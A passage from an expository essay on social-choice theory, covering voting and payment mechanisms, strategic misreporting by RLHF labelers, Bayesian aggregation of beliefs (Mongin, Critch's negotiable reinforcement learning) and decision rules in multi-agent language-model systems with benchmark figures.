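B wins although 100 of the 101 voters prefer A, each by 9 points, and the last prefers B by only 1. A's total is also higher, 1,459 to 560. B wins because the lone voter's score for B happens to be the median. If that voter had given B 8 points, A would have won.

Laslier explains the result by noting that, with an odd number of voters, the median is the lowest score left after we set aside the largest possible minority of the lowest scores. Majority judgment therefore picks the option that guarantees a bare majority the highest score, however low everyone else's scores are. For B, the scores set aside are the 50 zeros. Majority judgment is an example of the positional dictatorship described earlier, with the middle position determining the outcome.

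The median agrees with majority rule when voters are polarized, meaning that the higher a voter scores A, the lower they score B. If we line up an odd number of voters from A's strongest supporter to B's, the middle voter has the median score for both options. If that voter prefers A, so does everyone on A's side of the line, and together they form a majority.

Voters can still gain by misreporting. A voter who already scores A above its median cannot help A by scoring it even higher. But in Laslier's example, one of the 50 voters who scored B at 11 could make A win by scoring B at 0 instead, which would lower B's median from 10 to 0.

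Laslier also adapts an example by Zahid in which nine friends choose between two restaurants. Restaurant A has a median grade of "Quite good" and B has "Acceptable", so A wins. Two latecomers then grade A "Excellent" and B "Very good". A's median stays the same but B's rises above it to "Good", so adding two people who prefer A makes B win. This could not happen if the grades were summed, since each latecomer would add more to A's total than to B's.

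### Paying for influence

Payments can discourage exaggeration without a cap. The Clarke pivot rule, the usual form of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism described earlier, charges each agent

(the others' highest total for any option) − (the others' total for the winning option).

In the two-plan example, if points are sums of money, agent 5 pays 4 and the others pay nothing. If agent 1 reported a margin of 8 for A instead of 1, A would win by 11 to 10. But agent 1 would pay 7, the amount by which B leads among the other agents, for a benefit worth only 1. If agent 5's true margin were 3, exaggerating to win would also leave it worse off, because it would still pay 4 for a benefit worth 3.

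An agent's report affects its payment only through the choice of winner, so an agent cannot lower the price by lying alone, but two agents together can. If agents 1 and 2 each report a margin of 20 for A, A wins by 42 to 10. A would still win by 22 to 10 if either agent were removed, so neither pays anything.

The pivot rule assumes that payments reduce every agent's utility at a constant rate. Ma and colleagues point out that this fails when agents have limited budgets or when the choice affects how soon they must pay. They show that an anonymous and neutral version exists only if the difference between what an agent would pay for two options doesn't depend on how much it is already paying. The rule also measures strength of preference by willingness to pay, so a rich agent with a mild preference can outbid a poor one whose livelihood is at stake.

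Quadratic voting, the k = 2 version of vote-buying described earlier, charges x² for x votes. If an extra vote is equally likely to change the result whoever buys it, agents buy votes in proportion to their stakes, so agent 5 buys ten times as many votes as agent 1 and pays a hundred times as much. Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, show that the chance that an extra vote changes the result differs between voters in equilibrium. Quadratic voting is still asymptotically efficient, meaning that the proportion of possible value it loses shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows.

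Some versions use credits instead of money. As *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020) explains, a group can give everyone equal credits or allocate them according to how much stock each member holds. Equal credits prevent the rich from buying more votes, but they don't show how much one person has at stake compared with another. If each agent has 100 credits for a single decision and no other use for them, everyone casts 10 votes and the group is back to majority rule.

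Voters' use of credits shows more about their preferences when the credits cover several decisions. Someone with 100 credits can cast 10 votes on one issue or 5 on each of four. But a person who cares deeply about all four issues still has no more influence than one who cares a little about all four. Giving everyone equal credits therefore treats them as having the same amount at stake overall, much as normalization does.

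Quadratic prices also make votes cheaper when several people split the purchase. One person pays 100 for ten votes, but ten people who buy one each pay only 10 in total. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) identifies collusion to exploit this as the method's most worrying weakness. According to *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025), two voters who each care about a different project can increase their voting power by a factor of √2, or about 41%, if each spends half their tokens on the other's project. One person can also get ten times as many votes by splitting the same tokens among 100 fake accounts, so quadratic voting needs a reliable way to check identities.

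### Strategic feedback in reward learning

Developers face the same problem when they train AI models on many people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, labelers compare pairs of answers. The developer fits a reward function to their choices and trains the model to give answers with high rewards. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work by Siththaranjan and colleagues showing that this process can act like a Borda count, which gives labelers a reason to misreport their preferences.

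*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines methods that estimate a separate reward function for each labeler and then combine them. As in the Moral Machine proposal, a labeler's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features. Suppose answer a has features (1/2, 1/2) and answer b has (3/4, 0). Labeler 1 cares only about the first feature and labeler 2 only about the second, each with a weight of 1. The total reward is 1 for a and 3/4 for b, so a wins. If labeler 1 pretends to dislike the second feature by reporting weights of (1, −1), the total for a falls to 1/2 while the total for b stays at 3/4, so b wins. Labeler 1's true reward rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

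One labeler can do far more damage than this. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which the others strongly favour one answer as a group, but each has a weaker preference than the limit on reports allows. With 11 labelers and a limit of 10 on the length of each weight vector, we can write it as:

| | Answer a | Answer b |
|---|---|---|
| True reward for each of 10 labelers | 0.9999 | 0 |
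| True reward for labeler 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| True total | 9.999 | 0.01 |
| Labeler 1's false report | 0 | 9.9995 |
| Total with the false report | 9.999 | 9.9995 |

Answer b has a third feature that nobody cares about. Labeler 1 claims to value it as much as the limit allows, and the model learns to give b. The total true reward falls by 99.9%, while labeler 1 gains 0.01. The limit on reports does not prevent this because the other ten labelers use only a tenth of the influence they are allowed. If they also exaggerated up to the limit, a would win easily.

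Preventing all such manipulation limits the total reward a method can guarantee. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and its extension to lotteries to show that, without further assumptions, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible total reward with k labelers. Dictatorship, for example, is strategyproof, but if the dictator slightly prefers an answer that is worthless to everyone else over one that everyone values almost fully, the group gets about 1 unit of reward instead of nearly k.

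Their proposed remedy takes the median of the labelers' weights for each feature, and assumes that the model can adjust each feature independently. The method is strategyproof if the developer knows each labeler's reported weights exactly. If the developer has to estimate them from n comparisons per labeler, a labeler may gain something by lying. The upper bound on this gain shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so a hundred times as much data reduces it to about a tenth.

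With an odd number of labelers, using the median weight for each feature amounts to a majority vote, because the median is positive exactly when most labelers want more of that feature. If three labelers have weights of 1, 1 and −10, the median is 1 and the model increases the feature, although the sum is −8. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the total reward approaches the best possible as the number of labelers and the amount of data grow, but their proof relies on the median being close to the average, which it is not in this example.

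In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) remove the gain from exaggeration by recording only which of two answers each person prefers. A rule then combines these votes separately for each question. If another vote for an answer never makes the model less likely to choose it, nobody can gain by lying. Majority rule on each question and random dictatorship both meet this condition.

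Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that standard training on pooled comparisons can already have the same effect on everyone's welfare, on average, as a random dictatorship, which picks a labeler at random for each question and copies their choice. This happens when labelers always choose the answer they prefer, each labeler's share of the comparisons is the same for every question, and the model later faces the same mix of questions. The result assumes that the model picks each answer with a probability based on its reward. If the model always gives the answer with the highest combined reward, as in the example with 11 labelers, labelers can still gain by exaggerating.

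Ignoring strength of preference can greatly reduce welfare when a few people care intensely and most others mildly prefer the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss under random dictatorship then has no limit, unless the measure of welfare counts only one person. They found only limited losses in data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed about which considerations counted in an option's favour but differed about how much they mattered.

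## When agents hold different beliefs as well as different goals

Even if all agents report their utilities honestly, they may disagree about what a plan will lead to. The group then has to combine beliefs as well as goals, which is harder than combining goals alone because agents can support the same plan for contradictory reasons.

Harsanyi's theorem avoids the problem by assuming that all the agents give each outcome of a lottery the same probability. Economists who drop this assumption usually work with a model that Leonard Savage published in 1954. In Savage's model, a plan x leads to a consequence x(s) in each possible state of the world s. Agent i has a probability pᵢ(s) for each state as well as a utility for each consequence, and its expected utility for the plan is

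Eᵢ(x) = the sum of pᵢ(s) × uᵢ(x(s)) over all states s.

### Two ways to add expected utilities

A group can calculate each agent's expected utility using that agent's own probabilities and then add up the results. Alternatively, it can settle on one set of probabilities and use it for every agent. Both methods give the same total when the agents agree about the probabilities, but they can recommend opposite choices when the agents disagree.

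Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give the example of two gentlemen who are considering a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. If each is 85% sure that he will win, each has an expected utility from fighting of

0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.1,

so both prefer to fight. Adding up their own expected utilities gives 0.2 for the duel and 0 for calling it off. But one of them will win and the other will die, so the total utility after a duel is certain to be 1 − 5 = −4. Any single set of probabilities therefore favours calling it off. The gentlemen cannot both be right, since their chances of winning add up to 170%.

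### Why the group must follow one member

The Pareto condition requires the group to prefer the duel, because both members do. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation*, proved that this kind of conflict is general. They consider procedures that form the group's beliefs from the members' beliefs alone and its utilities from the members' utilities alone, and then maximize expected utility. If such a procedure adopts every belief that all members share, and never picks a plan when every member prefers another, one agent must dictate the group's beliefs.

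Mongin (1993), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, a working paper that became a 1995 article, reached a similar conclusion without assuming that the group combines beliefs and utilities separately. The argument is short when there are two agents. As in Harsanyi's theorem, the Pareto condition makes the group's expected utility a weighted sum of the agents' expected utilities. Leaving aside constants, the value that a consequence c contributes in state s is therefore

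w₁p₁(s)u₁(c) + w₂p₂(s)u₂(c).

Each agent's utility counts for more in the states that the agent thinks likely. Suppose there are two states and the agents have equal weights. If agent 1 gives the first state a probability of 90% and agent 2 gives it 10%, agent 1's utilities count nine times as much as agent 2's in the first state and a ninth as much in the second. But a rational agent in Savage's model has one utility function, which applies in every state. Unless the two agents' utilities are essentially the same or exactly opposed, no single function matches both ratios, so the group can fit the model only if one agent's weight is zero. The group then has the other agent's beliefs and utilities, which makes that agent a dictator.

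Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* gives conditions under which a larger group must adopt one agent's beliefs or utilities. If no agent's beliefs are a weighted combination of the others', the group must adopt one agent's utilities. If no agent's utilities are a weighted combination of the others' plus a constant, it must adopt one agent's beliefs. When both conditions hold, the beliefs and utilities must come from the same agent. If the Pareto condition is strengthened to let any agent break a tie, no rule remains, because even a dictatorship violates it when the dictator is indifferent and someone else is not.

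Some groups that don't meet these conditions can avoid dictatorship. Suppose four agents each hold a different combination of two beliefs and two utility functions. With equal weights, their expected utilities add up to the same total as if all four held the average of the two beliefs, so the group can act as one rational agent without following any single member.

The problem remains when agents have imprecise beliefs. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), each agent may have a set of probability distributions instead of a single distribution. The paper combines the Pareto condition with a requirement that the group find A at least as good as B only if some member does. The group can then give weight to several agents only if they all share one precise distribution. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025)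 gives an impossibility result for a broader class of imprecise beliefs.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, argues that a group has no duty to respect the kind of agreement that leads to the duel. He calls it spurious unanimity. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some dislike the traditional way of life and expect the bridge to end it. The others want to keep that way of life and expect the bridge only to make it a little more convenient. Mongin thinks an international organization should not treat their agreement as a reason to pay for the bridge.

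He argues that a bare preference is not a reason for anyone else to act. Someone who decides for a group needs reasons, which must come from its members. If the members' reasons conflict, their agreement doesn't settle what the decision-maker should do, and it doesn't count against the bridge either.

Allowing two people to take a risk with their own property is different from holding that the group as a whole is better off when they do. One can reply this way to the objection that the argument above gives too little weight to consent, since people make bets and buy shares from each other because they disagree, and we usually let them. Gilboa and colleagues similarly argue that the gentlemen's agreement does not justify the duel, without arguing that society should forbid it.

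Gilboa and colleagues therefore restrict the Pareto condition to plans whose consequences have the same probabilities in everyone's view. The group's utilities must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and its beliefs must also be a weighted sum of theirs. For example, if every agent thinks an event has a 50% chance, everyone is indifferent between winning a prize if it happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't. The condition requires the group to be indifferent too, so the group must also give the event a 50% chance.

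The restricted condition removes the need for a dictator but, like Harsanyi's theorem, still allows one agent to have all the weight.

### A machine that serves several principals

The computer scientist Andrew Critch kept the full Pareto condition and asked what it requires of a machine that acts for several people, companies or countries. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), he hoped to make sharing a powerful AI system more attractive than racing to build rival ones. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) presents the same result and calls the parties principals.

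The principals agree on a policy, which tells the machine what to do after every possible sequence of observations and actions. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another, with each principal judging by its own beliefs. Critch proves that such a policy always maximizes a weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities, and that the machine must therefore choose its actions as follows:

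1. Start with the weights that the principals have agreed on.
2. After each observation, multiply each principal's weight by the probability that its beliefs gave to that observation, in light of the machine's earlier observations and actions.
3. For each available action, calculate each principal's expected utility using that principal's own beliefs, updated on everything observed so far.
4. Multiply these expected utilities by the current weights, add the results and choose the action with the highest total.

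Step 3 depends on what the machine will do later, so we have to work backwards from the final decision. With two principals, the action chosen after a history h maximizes

w₁L₁(h)E₁(a, h) + w₂L₂(h)E₂(a, h),

where Lⱼ(h) is the probability that principal j's beliefs gave to the observations in h, given the machine's actions, and Eⱼ(a, h) is principal j's expected utility if the machine now takes action a.

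The factor Lⱼ(h) comes from the definition of expected utility. Before the machine starts, a principal's expected utility from a policy is the sum, over all possible histories, of each history's probability times the expected utility if it occurs. The machine's actions after one history don't affect what happens after another, so it can maximize the weighted sum separately for each history. Each principal's term in that sum already includes the probability that principal gave to the history.

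These are the same state-by-state weights that led to a dictator in Mongin's theorem. Critch's machine avoids the theorem because its goals depend on what it observes, whereas Mongin requires a group to have the same utilities in every state. Mongin notes that the impossibility disappears if a group's utilities may vary freely between states, but the group's choices then no longer reveal a definite set of beliefs. He thinks this departs too far from the usual theory of rational choice.

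### Betting on a cake

Critch illustrates the result with Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Neither cares about the colour.

If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

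A robot with fixed weights cannot follow this policy. If Alice's share of the weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot splits the cake whatever its colour. Above 2/3 Alice always gets all of it, and below 1/3 Bob does. If the weights instead start equal and can shift, a red cake raises Alice's share to 90% and a green one lowers it to 10%, so the robot gives all of a red cake to Alice and all of a green one to Bob.

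Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested such a machine in a simulated grid world. Principal 1 wanted it to reach one goal and believed that its moves always worked. Principal 2 wanted it to reach another goal and believed that a move failed 20% of the time. In a world where moves always worked, the machine first headed for principal 2's goal, then turned towards principal 1's after eight successful moves. Each success was 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as likely under principal 1's beliefs as under principal 2's, so eight successes multiplied the ratio of principal 1's weight to principal 2's by about six. In a world where moves could fail, the machine's first move failed. Principal 1 had considered this impossible, so principal 1's weight fell to zero.

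### How quickly one principal takes over

Suppose two principals start with equal weights, and each observation is three times as likely under principal 1's beliefs as under principal 2's.

| Observations | Ratio of weights | Principal 1's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 96.4% |
| 4 | 81 to 1 | 98.8% |
| 5 | 243 to 1 | 99.6% |

If both principals' utilities run from 0 to 1, principal 1 now prevails whenever its margin is above 1/243, or about 0.004. That makes it a dominant agent, even though the principals started with equal weights. A larger starting weight for principal 2 would only have delayed this. If it had started with 90% of the weight, the two would have been equal after two observations, and principal 1 would have had 27 times as much weight after five.

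Principal 2 can regain influence if later observations fit its beliefs better than principal 1's. Five observations that are each three times as likely under principal 2's beliefs would make the weights equal again. But if principal 2 gave zero probability to something that happened, its weight is zero, and no later observation can raise it. The machine then considers only principal 1's goals, even when principal 1 is indifferent between actions. If both principals gave zero probability to what happened, both weights are zero and the formula permits any action.

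A principal can avoid losing all its weight at once by never treating an event as impossible. If principal 2 had given the event a probability of 0.001 and principal 1 had given it 0.9, the ratio of their weights would have changed by a factor of 900. If they had started with equal weights, seven later observations that each favoured principal 2 by three to one would have given principal 2 the larger weight again.

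### Is the loss of influence a fault?

The main defence of shifting weights is that both principals agreed to them. Each expected to gain based on its own beliefs, without having to accept the other's, and any fixed weights would have left at least one of them worse off in its own estimation.

The cake bet is nevertheless another case of spurious unanimity. The bet produces a total utility of 30 whatever the cake's colour, while splitting the cake would produce 40. Alice and Bob both choose the bet because each expects to win. If the gentlemen's agreement does not justify a duel, there is reason to doubt that Alice and Bob's agreement makes the bet the better policy.

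Shifting weights also give agents who predict well more control over goals. But a country doesn't care less about its citizens because it forecasts the weather badly. Critch shows that the machine behaves as if one principal were right about both the world and what to pursue, and it were unsure which one. He calls this link between facts and values a fiction that makes the mathematics work, and notes that many people consider it a mistake to mix the two.

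A Pareto optimal agreement can still be unfair. Critch points out that a machine that serves only principal 1 from the start is Pareto optimal. One reviewer of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimal policies, because they often prefer a fair agreement to an efficient one that favours the other side.

The rule does not always give principals a reason to report their beliefs honestly, although another reviewer thought it did because accurate predictions earn weight. In the cake example, suppose the starting weights stay equal but Alice claims to think that red and green are equally likely. A red cake raises her share of the weight to 0.5/0.6, or 83%, so she still gets all of it. A green cake lowers her share to 0.5/1.4, or 36%, so the robot splits the cake. By her true beliefs, lying raises her expected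 utility from 27 to 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29. Bob's expected utility, by his own beliefs, falls from 27 to 18.

A principal who agreed to the terms may not keep to them after losing. Bob expects 27 before the robot sees the cake, but he will get nothing once the cake looks red. If the loser can always stop the robot and force an equal split, both get 20 whatever the colour, and the gain that made the bet attractive disappears. Critch and Russell therefore say that such contracts could help only if the principals remain willing to uphold them after the bets are settled. In an experiment by Desai and colleagues, the reward that the losing party, Principal 2, expected to receive fell sharply when the machine shifted away from that principal's goal. They note that a party in this position may want to end the cooperation.

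A principal whose weight has fallen to zero is the most tempted to break the agreement. If it thought an event impossible, it expected to lose nothing by promising to give up all control in that event, so it would have made the promise in return for even the smallest benefit in other events. When the event happens, the principal has nothing left to lose within the agreement. Whether it complies then depends on whether it can take back control and on what it would get outside the agreement.

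Economists have found a similar pattern in markets. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) studies economies in which people can trade on every possible event. In any Pareto-optimal allocation, only people's patience and beliefs determine who survives in the long run. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way of judging welfare under which borrowing limits and other restrictions on trade can be desirable when beliefs differ.

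The equivalent for a shared machine would be a minimum weight for each principal. This would give the loser a reason to stay, but it would limit the bets the principals can make. In the cake example, a minimum weight of 40% would make the robot split the cake every time, so each principal would expect 20 instead of 27.

### Averaging beliefs instead

Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism*, takes the other approach and gives the group a single set of beliefs. The rule averages the agents' probabilities, rescales their utilities as in relative utilitarianism, and picks the plan with the highest value of

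the sum, over all states s, of p̄(s) × [v₁(x(s)) + … + vₙ(x(s))],

where p̄(s) is the average probability of state s and vᵢ is agent i's rescaled utility.

In the cake example, this rule splits the cake. The table compares the rule with one Yves Sprumont proposed in 2019, which uses the same rescaled utilities but lets each agent keep its own beliefs.

| Beliefs used | Total for the bet | Total for an equal split | Choice |
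|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent's own | 1.80 | 1.33 | Bet |
| The average | 1.00 | 1.33 | Split |

Sprumont's rule satisfies the full Pareto condition but does not always treat the group as one rational agent. Brandl's rule does the reverse. *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences* describes rules that mix the two kinds of total, giving weight λ to the total based on the agents' own beliefs and 1 − λ to the total based on their average belief. Such a rule chooses the bet when λ is above 5/12.

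Brandl derives belief averaging from six conditions. The most important is a restricted form of monotonicity, which applies when a group is indifferent between two plans and a new member joins. If the new member's beliefs give each plan's consequences the same probabilities as the group's do, the new member's preference must break the tie. Another condition extends Dhillon and Mertens's independence of redundant options to uncertain plans. The others are continuity, anonymity, that a group of one has its member's preferences, and that no agent can impose its beliefs on the rest.

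Brandl restricts monotonicity because of cases like this one. Plan F leads to consequence a in state 1 and b in state 2, while plan G always leads to c.

| | Probability of state 1 | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c | Expected utility of F | Expected utility of G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Bill | 10% | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Ann is indifferent and Bill prefers F, so the stronger Pareto condition ranks F above G. But total utility in either state is 1 under F and 1.7 under G, so belief averaging selects G, although neither Ann nor Bill prefers it.

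Belief averaging also separates influence over beliefs from influence over goals. Suppose the two principals in the 243-to-1 example average their beliefs at the start, and the group then updates the average by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. After the five observations, principal 1's beliefs count 243 times as much as principal 2's in the group's forecasts, but their utilities still count equally. Suppose the group must then choose between two plans whose consequences are certain, and principal 1 prefers A by 0.1 while principal 2 prefers B by 1. The group chooses B under belief averaging, whereas Critch's machine chooses A because 243 × 0.1 is greater than 1.

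However, the result can depend on whether the group averages the agents' probabilities before or after they update on new evidence. Suppose one agent gives a hypothesis a probability of 90% and another gives it 10%, and they then see evidence that is three times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. If the group averages first, its probability rises from 50% to 75%. If the agents update first, they reach about 96% and 25%, which average about 61%.

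Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, shows that a group whose preferences must also follow Bayes' rule has to combine beliefs geometrically, while still adding utilities. With two equally weighted agents, this means multiplying their probabilities for each state, taking the square root and rescaling the results to add up to 1. In the example, the group reaches 75% whether it combines beliefs before or after updating them. But if one agent gives a state zero probability, the group must too, whatever the other agents think. That agent can therefore prevent the group from preparing for the state at all, whereas under Critch's rule it would lose all its influence if the state occurred.

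Neither kind of average works well when agents have seen different evidence. Mongin describes an urn in which a small share of the balls, say 10%, are white. Two agents each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Each then estimates the chance that the number of white balls drawn is even. An agent who has drawn a white ball says 10%, because the number is even only if the other ball is white too. If both agents say 10%, either average is also 10%. But an agent says 10% only after drawing a white ball, so both balls were white and the number is certainly even.

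Agents who hear each other's answers can change their own estimates. Critch's theorem assumes that the principals have already done so, and that each knows what the others believe and sees no reason to revise its own view. Critch acknowledges that this is unrealistic when one principal has observed things that another has not, and suggests that a principal might give up some of its weight in exchange for the information.

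## How groups of language-model agents decide

Developers often give the same problem to several language-model agents, either by running one model several times with different instructions or by combining different models. When the agents disagree, the system can count votes, add up scores or let one agent decide.

Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, surveyed 52 such systems:

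| How the system decides | Number of systems |
|---|---|
| One appointed agent decides | 23 |
| Plurality, majority or unanimous agreement | 13 |
| Sum of utilities | 1 |
| No group decision, or none specified | 15 |

The appointed agent usually had a title such as leader, judge, critic or planner. One of the 23 systems used a small committee instead. The 15 systems that made no group decision included simulations of social life and pipelines that pass work from one agent to the next. The only system that summed utilities used language models to represent individual people.

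Zhao and colleagues call a system dictatorial when one agent decides, even if that agent consults the others. This fits the earlier definition as long as the agent can ignore their advice.

### Ten agents against two

Zhao and colleagues criticize all three methods. A system with a deciding agent depends entirely on that agent, and plurality can reject an option that beats every other in two-way votes. They warn that if a system adds up utilities, an uneven distribution could easily make it violate the majority criterion, and the group could even "collapse to autocratic" if one agent's utilities had a dominant effect.

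In one example, ten of 12 agents prefer Amber to Blue, but Blue wins because the other two agents' combined margin for Blue exceeds the ten agents' combined margin for Amber, which gives Blue the higher total utility. If each of the ten prefers Amber by 1 point, Blue wins when each of the other two prefers it by 6 points, a total of 12 against 10. Neither of the two could outweigh the ten alone, so the majority loses even though no single agent is dominant.

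Whether one agent could dominate such a group depends on the limits on utilities. With equal weights and whole-number scores from 0 to 10, one agent's 10-point preference can outweigh nine others who each prefer the rival option by one point, but it can never outweigh eleven who prefer the rival. In a group of 12, one agent therefore can't overrule all the others, but two could overrule the other ten.

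If utilities have no limit, one agent can outweigh any number of others. An agent with a large enough weight can do the same. The warning that one agent can override a group is therefore correct for systems whose designers assign utilities to the agents without putting them on a common scale. Even in those systems, a dominant agent is not necessarily a dictator in the strict sense.

### Ten copies of one model

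Zhao and colleagues also compared decision rules in an experiment with eight language models. For each model, they ran ten agents that differed only in the "rater" number they were given. Each agent ranked the possible answers to multiple-choice questions without seeing the others' rankings. For range voting, the agents also gave scores. The group was right if the winning option was the correct answer.

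One of the three tests was MMLU, which has four-option questions in 57 subjects. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models, as of 2024.

| Model | One agent's ballot | Range voting | Plurality | Deciding agent | Deciding agent shown random ballots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.6 | 80.7 | 82.5 | 82.1 | 70.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.8 | 63.0 | 65.9 | 64.7 | 36.9 |
| Llama-3-70b | 73.3 | 74.9 | 73.9 | 70.1 | 62.6 |
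| Llama-3-8b | 45.0 | 37.7 | 45.9 | 36.5 | 32.2 |

The first column of scores comes from picking one of the ten ballots at random, which is the uniform random dictatorship described earlier. Plurality did better than this for all four models, while range voting did better for three and worse for Llama-3-8b.

A single GPT-4 agent did much better when it had to score the options as well as rank them, and adding more agents made little difference. Adding up scores was therefore not the main reason for GPT-4's improvement under range voting.

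The fall for Llama-3-8b is also hard to interpret. Zhao and colleagues counted a question only if all ten agents returned complete ballots in the right format. The Llama-3-8b agents did so for 1,253 of the 5,700 questions when they had to score the options and 1,946 when they only had to rank them, so the 37.7% and 45.0% come from different sets of questions. GPT-4's figures are more reliable because its agents returned valid ballots for more than 5,500 questions under both methods.

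On the other two tests, GPT-4 gained much less from voting. Plurality voting raised its accuracy by 0.4 percentage points on both MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options per question, and ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

The last column of the table shows that bad advice could largely determine the deciding agent's answers, even though that agent had all the formal power. GPT-3.5 did far worse when it saw random ballots than when one agent answered alone. On ARC-Challenge its score fell to 29.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

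In another test, Zhao and colleagues gradually replaced the ten agents with ones that voted at random. The system with an informed deciding agent failed first, because it cannot work once that agent is unreliable. Most voting rules kept working until four of the ten agents were voting at random.

Random voters are a much weaker threat than a dominant agent. With four options, four random voters give each option one extra vote on average, so their votes largely cancel out. An agent with very large utilities would always push the total towards its favourite.

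Zhao and colleagues argued that a group could collapse into autocracy, but they did not measure this because they gave no agent unusually large utilities. Their agents also had no conflicting interests, since all of them were trying to find the correct answer to each question. The researchers acknowledge that multiple-choice tests are an imperfect substitute for decisions with no right answer.

### Votes and deciding agents in later tests

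Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentCDM*, repeated the comparison on the same three tests with five models and five answers per question. Across all models and tests, a single agent averaged 65.9%, plurality 65.8% and an informed deciding agent 66.0%. GPT-4 did not repeat its large gain on MMLU, scoring 84.7% alone and 84.5% with plurality. The benefits of voting in the 2024 experiment may therefore depend heavily on how the researchers prompted the models.

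The 2025 experiment also included a deciding agent with seven billion parameters, trained to list competing answers and look for evidence against each one. It raised the overall average to 77.5%. The results on MMLU-Pro suggest where the improvement came from:

| Model giving the advice | Its accuracy alone | Accuracy with the trained decider |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32.5% | 61.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 63.7% |
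| GLM-4-9B | 47.4% | 63.9% |
| Qwen-2-72B | 49.2% | 65.7% |
| GPT-4 | 69.0% | 71.0% |

The advisers' own accuracy varied by 36.5 points, but the final accuracy varied by only 9.2, so the decider seems to have relied mostly on its own ability to answer the questions. A weak decider can also lower a stronger model's accuracy. When an ordinary seven-billion-parameter model followed a similar procedure without the special training, it reduced GPT-4's score on MMLU from 84.7% to 74.7%.

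Range voting did better when Chen, Wang and colleagues tested it on medical diagnosis in *When Agents Disagree* (2026). They ran five agents on each of five models, giving each agent a different method of reasoning. The agents assigned probabilities to possible diseases, and range voting picked the disease with the highest total. It beat plurality for four of the five models, with the largest gain for Llama-3.1-8B, from 54.1% to 57.9%. It also beat an informed deciding agent for three of the five.

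Since each agent's probabilities add up to at most 1, no agent can put one disease more than 1 ahead of another. An overconfident agent can still prevail over several cautious ones, as in this example:

| | Flu | Bronchitis | Margin for bronchitis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 to 4, each | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| Agent 5 | 0.05 | 0.95 | +0.90 |
| Total | 2.05 | 2.15 | +0.10 |

Agent 5 is dominant here because it is surer than the others, which is helpful only if it has good reason to be.

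*From Debate to Decision* (2026) gives a condition under which changes in the agents' reports cannot affect the winner. Suppose a group takes a weighted average of probabilities, and none of agent i's probabilities changes by more than εᵢ. The leading option stays ahead if its lead is greater than

2 × (w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + wₙεₙ).

With five equally weighted agents, one agent therefore cannot overturn a lead of more than 0.4. The average lead in the diagnosis example is only 0.02. An agent with more than half the weight can overturn any lead, which matches the earlier threshold for imposing a winner.

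### Voting and consensus

Some systems have agents discuss a question until enough of them agree. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compares this with voting, using groups of three agents. It tests four kinds of vote and three levels of consensus: more than half, more than two thirds and unanimity.

With Llama 3 8B, consensus outscored voting by an average of 2.8 percentage points on three knowledge tests. Voting outscored consensus by an average of 13.2 points on three reasoning tests, but nearly all of that gap came from two tests. Voting scored 54.8% against 28.4% for consensus on murder mysteries, and 56.7% against 43.6% on reading comprehension. The two methods almost tied on the third.

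One kind of vote let each agent divide up to 25 points among the answers. Like other capped scores, this can let one agent override a majority. If two agents split their points 13 to 12 in favour of A and the third gives all 25 to B, B wins by 49 points to 26. Under approval voting, agents often approved every answer, and 59% of the discussions ended without a decision.

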